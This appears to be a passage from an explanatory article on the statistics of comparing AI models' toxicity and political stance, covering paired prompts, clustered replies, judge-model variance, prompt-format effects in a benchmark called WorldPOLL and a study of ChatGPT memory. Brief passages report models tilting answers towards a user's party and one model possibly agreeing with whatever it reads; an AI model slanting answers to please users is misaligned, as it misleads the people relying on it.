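Researchers should give every model the same prompts, because some prompts provoke abuse from almost any model. Comparing the models prompt by prompt then largely cancels out the effect of each prompt. If two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts and vary equally, this pairing halves the variance of the difference between their average scores, so an unpaired comparison would take twice as many prompts to reach the same precision.

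Repeated samples matter too. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, warns that one model can differ from itself between two runs by more than the published gap between two models. But 20 replies to one prompt contain less information than single replies to 20 prompts. If *K* is the number of replies per prompt and *ρ* the correlation between replies to the same prompt, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent replies by a factor of

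1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*

Suppose a model gives 20 replies to each of 500 prompts, 4 per cent of the replies are toxic, and the correlation between replies to the same prompt is 0.2. If a researcher treats the 10,000 replies as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.6 to 4.4 per cent. Treating the prompt as the unit widens the interval to between 3.2 and 4.8 per cent, because the 10,000 replies provide about as much information as 2,100 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for such intervals and recommends publishing them with the scores.

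Paraphrases of a question should also be counted together as one unit. Kaplan wrote six versions of each of 30 questions about self-interest and counted them as 30 units, not 180.

With more than two models, a single statistical model can handle all the scores together. Mandujano Reyes writes the score of model *m* on question *i* as

*s*ᵢₘ = *μ* + *α*ₘ + *δ*ᵢ + *γ*ᵢₘ

where *μ* is the overall average, *α*ₘ the effect of the model, *δ*ᵢ the effect of the question, and *γ*ᵢₘ whatever is left over. For toxicity, a positive *α*ₘ would mean that a model was ruder than average on the same prompts. The leftover term would be large where a model reacted unusually to a prompt, for example if only one model insulted a particular senator. Repeated replies help to separate such reactions from chance.

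If each reply is scored as either toxic or not toxic, researchers can model the log-odds of a toxic reply. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the American standards agency NIST, demonstrates this type of model for AI tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has developed a similar framework, HiBayES, for results with several levels, such as repeated answers to questions grouped by subject.

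Comparing many models makes false discoveries more likely. Four models form 6 pairs and nine models form 36. If all nine were equally toxic, testing each pair at the usual 5 per cent level would produce an average of 1.8 "significant" differences. In a simulation with four equally good models, Mandujano Reyes found at least one false difference 19 per cent of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of pairs. Among the six real models in the exam test, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 did afterwards.

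More prompts can't fix errors that come from the judge. Messing analysed three judge models' safety ratings of 141 answers. Differences in the judges' strictness accounted for 44 per cent of the variance in the average rating, and the wording of the instructions for less than 0.5 per cent. Strictness affects rankings somewhat less than the 44 per cent suggests, because a judge that is equally strict with every model shifts all the scores together. A further 17 per cent came from judges disagreeing about particular answers, which is more likely to change the models' order. Using three judges and three versions of the prompt halved the standard error, at nine times the cost.

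Kaplan, by contrast, found that most of the noise came from the tested model, not the judge. The study designs explain much of the difference. Kaplan compared versions of one model with the same judge, so the judge's constant biases cancelled out. Fiedler's results show that such biases may not cancel when the models come from different developers.

### How much the prompting method matters

Osman and colleagues built their November 2026 benchmark, *WorldPOLL*, to measure which political positions models support. It has 4,600 posts from X by about 200 politicians in 23 countries, with 100 from the ruling side and 100 from the opposition in each. The researchers translated the posts into English and removed those that seemed uncontroversial.

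The study used seven prompts for every post. Five were multiple-choice questions, one asked for a reply to the politician, and one asked for a comment to publish above the quoted post. A judge model, Gemma 3 27B, classified the two written responses as support, opposition, neutral or unsure.

The most detailed results come from 2,000 cases with Gemma 3 12B. In 1,460 of them, at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed. Among these, the multiple-choice stance matched the written reply in 60 per cent of cases and the quote comment in 55 per cent. All three methods agreed in 48.9 per cent of the 1,460 cases, or 36 per cent of the original 2,000. A researcher who used a questionnaire could therefore reach quite different conclusions from one who analysed replies, even with the same model and posts.

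The judge caused some of this disagreement. It matched human labels on 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 quote comments. If its errors were independent, a perfectly consistent model would appear to agree across all three methods only about 71 per cent of the time. However, the researchers examined 30 disagreements by hand and found only three wrong labels. In 22 of the responses examined, the model had expressed its stance weakly or with qualifications, which makes a single label somewhat arbitrary.

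The inconsistency also limits what the benchmark can show about a model's politics. GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported 4 of the 100 posts from Russia's ruling side and consistently opposed 17, but had no stable position for or against most of the rest. DictaLM, an Israeli model, never consistently opposed any political group in the five countries reported, but this may only mean that it tends to agree with whatever it reads.

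WorldPOLL measures stance, not toxicity. A model could oppose a post politely in all seven formats, or support it while insulting the politician's opponents. But toxicity could easily depend on the format too, since a public comment leaves much more room for an insult than a multiple-choice answer does.

### How much the user matters

An API test also leaves out the user's history. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026) describes an experiment in which Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races in the days before the American midterm elections of November 2026. A browser extension used each person's own account to ask ChatGPT about candidates, the government and local election news. It asked every question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with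 it off.

Judge models from Anthropic and OpenAI rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). Two answers without memory differ by chance, so the repeats served as a baseline for measuring the effect of memory. Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the scale) more than two answers without memory did. Memory moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average.

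These effects are statistically significant but small. ChatGPT told people outright how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the researchers found no substantial difference in tone. Memory therefore seems unlikely to change the result of a comparison when the models differ widely, though it could when they are close. The true effect of personalisation may be larger, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. The results are preliminary and cover slant in one company's chatbot, so they don't show whether a user who often swears at ChatGPT gets ruder answers.

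### What a sound claim looks like

A sound claim about toxicity names the version, task, instrument and date, and compares the result with what people write in the same situation. Here is an invented example:

"From 2 to 6 November 2026, the instruction-tuned 14B version of Model B was asked to write one reply to each of 2,000 posts by members of Congress. It ran at temperature 1 without a system prompt, and refused 1.5 per cent of the requests. The 'unbiased' version of Detoxify scored 3.1 per cent of its replies above 0.6 (95 per cent interval 2.3 to 3.9), compared with 5.2 per cent of real users' replies to the same posts."

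The figure for human replies matters because 3.1 per cent means little by itself. A rate that is mild for replies to politicians would be alarming for letters to constituents. Having people label a sample of replies from both the model and real users would strengthen the claim, because it would show whether Detoxify makes the same errors on each. To say that Model B is ruder than Model A, the researcher would also need to measure the difference between them on the same posts and report an uncertainty interval for that difference.

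To support a claim about whole model families, a researcher would have to test several versions from each developer, matched for size, tuning and release date, and count each version as one observation. Three Mistral models and three Gemini models would then give a sample of three per family, even if each model wrote 10,000 replies.

### Choosing with an imperfect ranking

A newspaper that wants a chatbot to answer readers' comments can't wait for a perfect study. It also has an easier question to answer than a researcher, because it only needs to know how the products behave, not why. If Model A is more polite than Model B only because A is newer or has had more tuning, the newspaper still gets a more polite chatbot by buying A.

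Large differences between models can persist when a different model conducts the audit. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a study of conversations about mental health, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest of nine chatbots for concerning behaviour. The researchers had first used an Anthropic model to conduct the audit, which could have favoured Claude. When they switched to an OpenAI model, Claude's score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 but was still the lowest. Some political differences are also hard to dismiss as noise. DeepSeek sided with the Chinese government on all five of Alali and colleagues' direct questions about China, while most of the other models opposed the government on each question.

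Small differences between models can be unreliable. Messing cites a study of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes, in which removing 0.003 per cent of the votes was enough to change the winner. But a buyer who picks the slightly worse of two nearly equal models loses little. Sorting models into a few broad groups would keep most of the useful information in a ranking without implying that fifth place is better than sixth. The buyer can then test two or three models from the top group with its own system prompt and a few hundred real comments, and have people read the replies.

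Regulators have more reason to be careful, because a company can tune its model to a known test or submit its best result from several attempts. Varying the prompts and judges makes this harder. In Messing's analysis, it cut the range of scores a company could exploit by about 43 per cent. Regulators could also require companies to disclose how they ran a test. NIST's draft AI 800-2 sets out voluntary practices for choosing, running and reporting automated tests, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Regulators could avoid ranking models by setting a maximum rate of toxic replies, but they would still have to correct for classifier errors. In the worked example, Model A would fail a limit of 4 per cent on the apparent rate, even though its true rate is 2 per cent.
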